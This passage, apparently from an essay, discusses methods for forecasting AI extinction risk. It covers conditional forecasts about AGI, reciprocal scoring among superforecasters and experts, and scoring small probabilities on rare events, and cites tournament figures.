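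A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic must therefore consider any large increase in their estimate unlikely. If they put the risk at 0.1%, for example, they can give at most a 10% chance to seeing an indicator that would raise their estimate to 1%.

Some popular indicators were uninformative. For example, knowing whether AI would speed up US economic growth before 2030 would not have changed the median participant's estimate on either side. One of the most informative indicators was whether respected people on a participant's own side would change their minds, but this is a poor test because those people would themselves need other evidence.

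Timing explains some of the disagreement that remained. Both groups thought AI was likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The groups gave similar probabilities to a broad set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. An indicator of how quickly control passes from people to machines would therefore be more useful than another benchmark score.

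If both sides commit in advance to an indicator and to how much they would revise their forecasts in response, one side can fairly be held to its stated revision when the result comes in. Without that commitment, either side can explain the result away. Even agreed indicators can't validate an estimate for 2100, because they test only the part of each side's reasoning that concerns the next few years.

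### Conditional forecasts

The Institute collected conditional forecasts in a survey after the tournament. The 78 superforecasters who answered had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, and in the survey they put it at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do rather than when it will arrive.

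Conditional forecasts also commit forecasters to revising their estimates if the condition is met. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk more than four times their unconditional estimate if AGI arrives by 2070. Anyone who cited the lower figure after AGI arrived would be citing a forecast that the superforecasters had already said they would abandon.

People may not revise their forecasts as they said they would. The specialists in the biosecurity study said that an AI system matching top virologists would raise the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 had met that condition, and its median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader. Once the panel learned the results of the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%. The panels were different people, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent,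 but the gap suggests that the 1.5% was a poor guide to what informed people would think once the condition was met. A conditional forecast can show whether a person's views fit together, but its final probability is as hard to score as the unconditional one.

### Predicting other forecasters

The tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and they scored higher the more accurate those predictions were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a stricter version in which organisers randomly assign elite forecasters to separate teams and each team predicts the other's median, which gives feedback in days instead of decades. If the teams can't collude and both are trying to be accurate, each team's best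 strategy is to work out the true answer, since the other team will be doing the same.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call this a silver standard, and report that it agrees closely with ordinary accuracy on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether it does so for questions about 2100. In the tournament, forecasters with better scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts 0.24%. This is weak support for the lower figures, because the expert group contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts for years, so they may know one another's opinions.

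Reciprocal scoring does not protect against an error that everyone shares. It measures agreement with a group, but the dispute is over whether the group is right. A superforecaster who predicted in 2022 that the others would give AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 would have earned an excellent reciprocal score, even though AI won the gold. The method is useful for finding people who understand the other side's views and for discouraging careless answers.

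### Records on other rare events

A forecaster's small probabilities can be tested on rare events that recur. If someone has given about 0.4% to each of 112 independent events and none has happened, that outcome is about 20 times as likely if the true rate is 0.38% as it is if the rate is 3%. A large tournament could supply that many questions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on forecasting mass atrocities, reports the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's finding that giving precise probabilities improved accuracy especially on very rare events such as these. Skilled forecasters can evidently make useful distinctions between very small probabilities.

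The scoring rule has to be sensitive enough to reward accurate forecasts of rare events. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% has a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% has one of 0.00001, a difference that would be too small to notice when averaged with ordinary questions. A forecaster who always gives disasters a near-zero probability will also look skilled until one happens. The Institute gives this as one reason the no-change rule did so well in its own scoring.

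The larger difficulty is choosing which rare events resemble extinction caused by AI. The tournament's two groups gave similar answers about events with historical precedent, such as natural pandemics, but disagreed about events without it. A good record on coups and epidemics shows that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate familiar dangers, but it can't show whether the danger from AI is similar.
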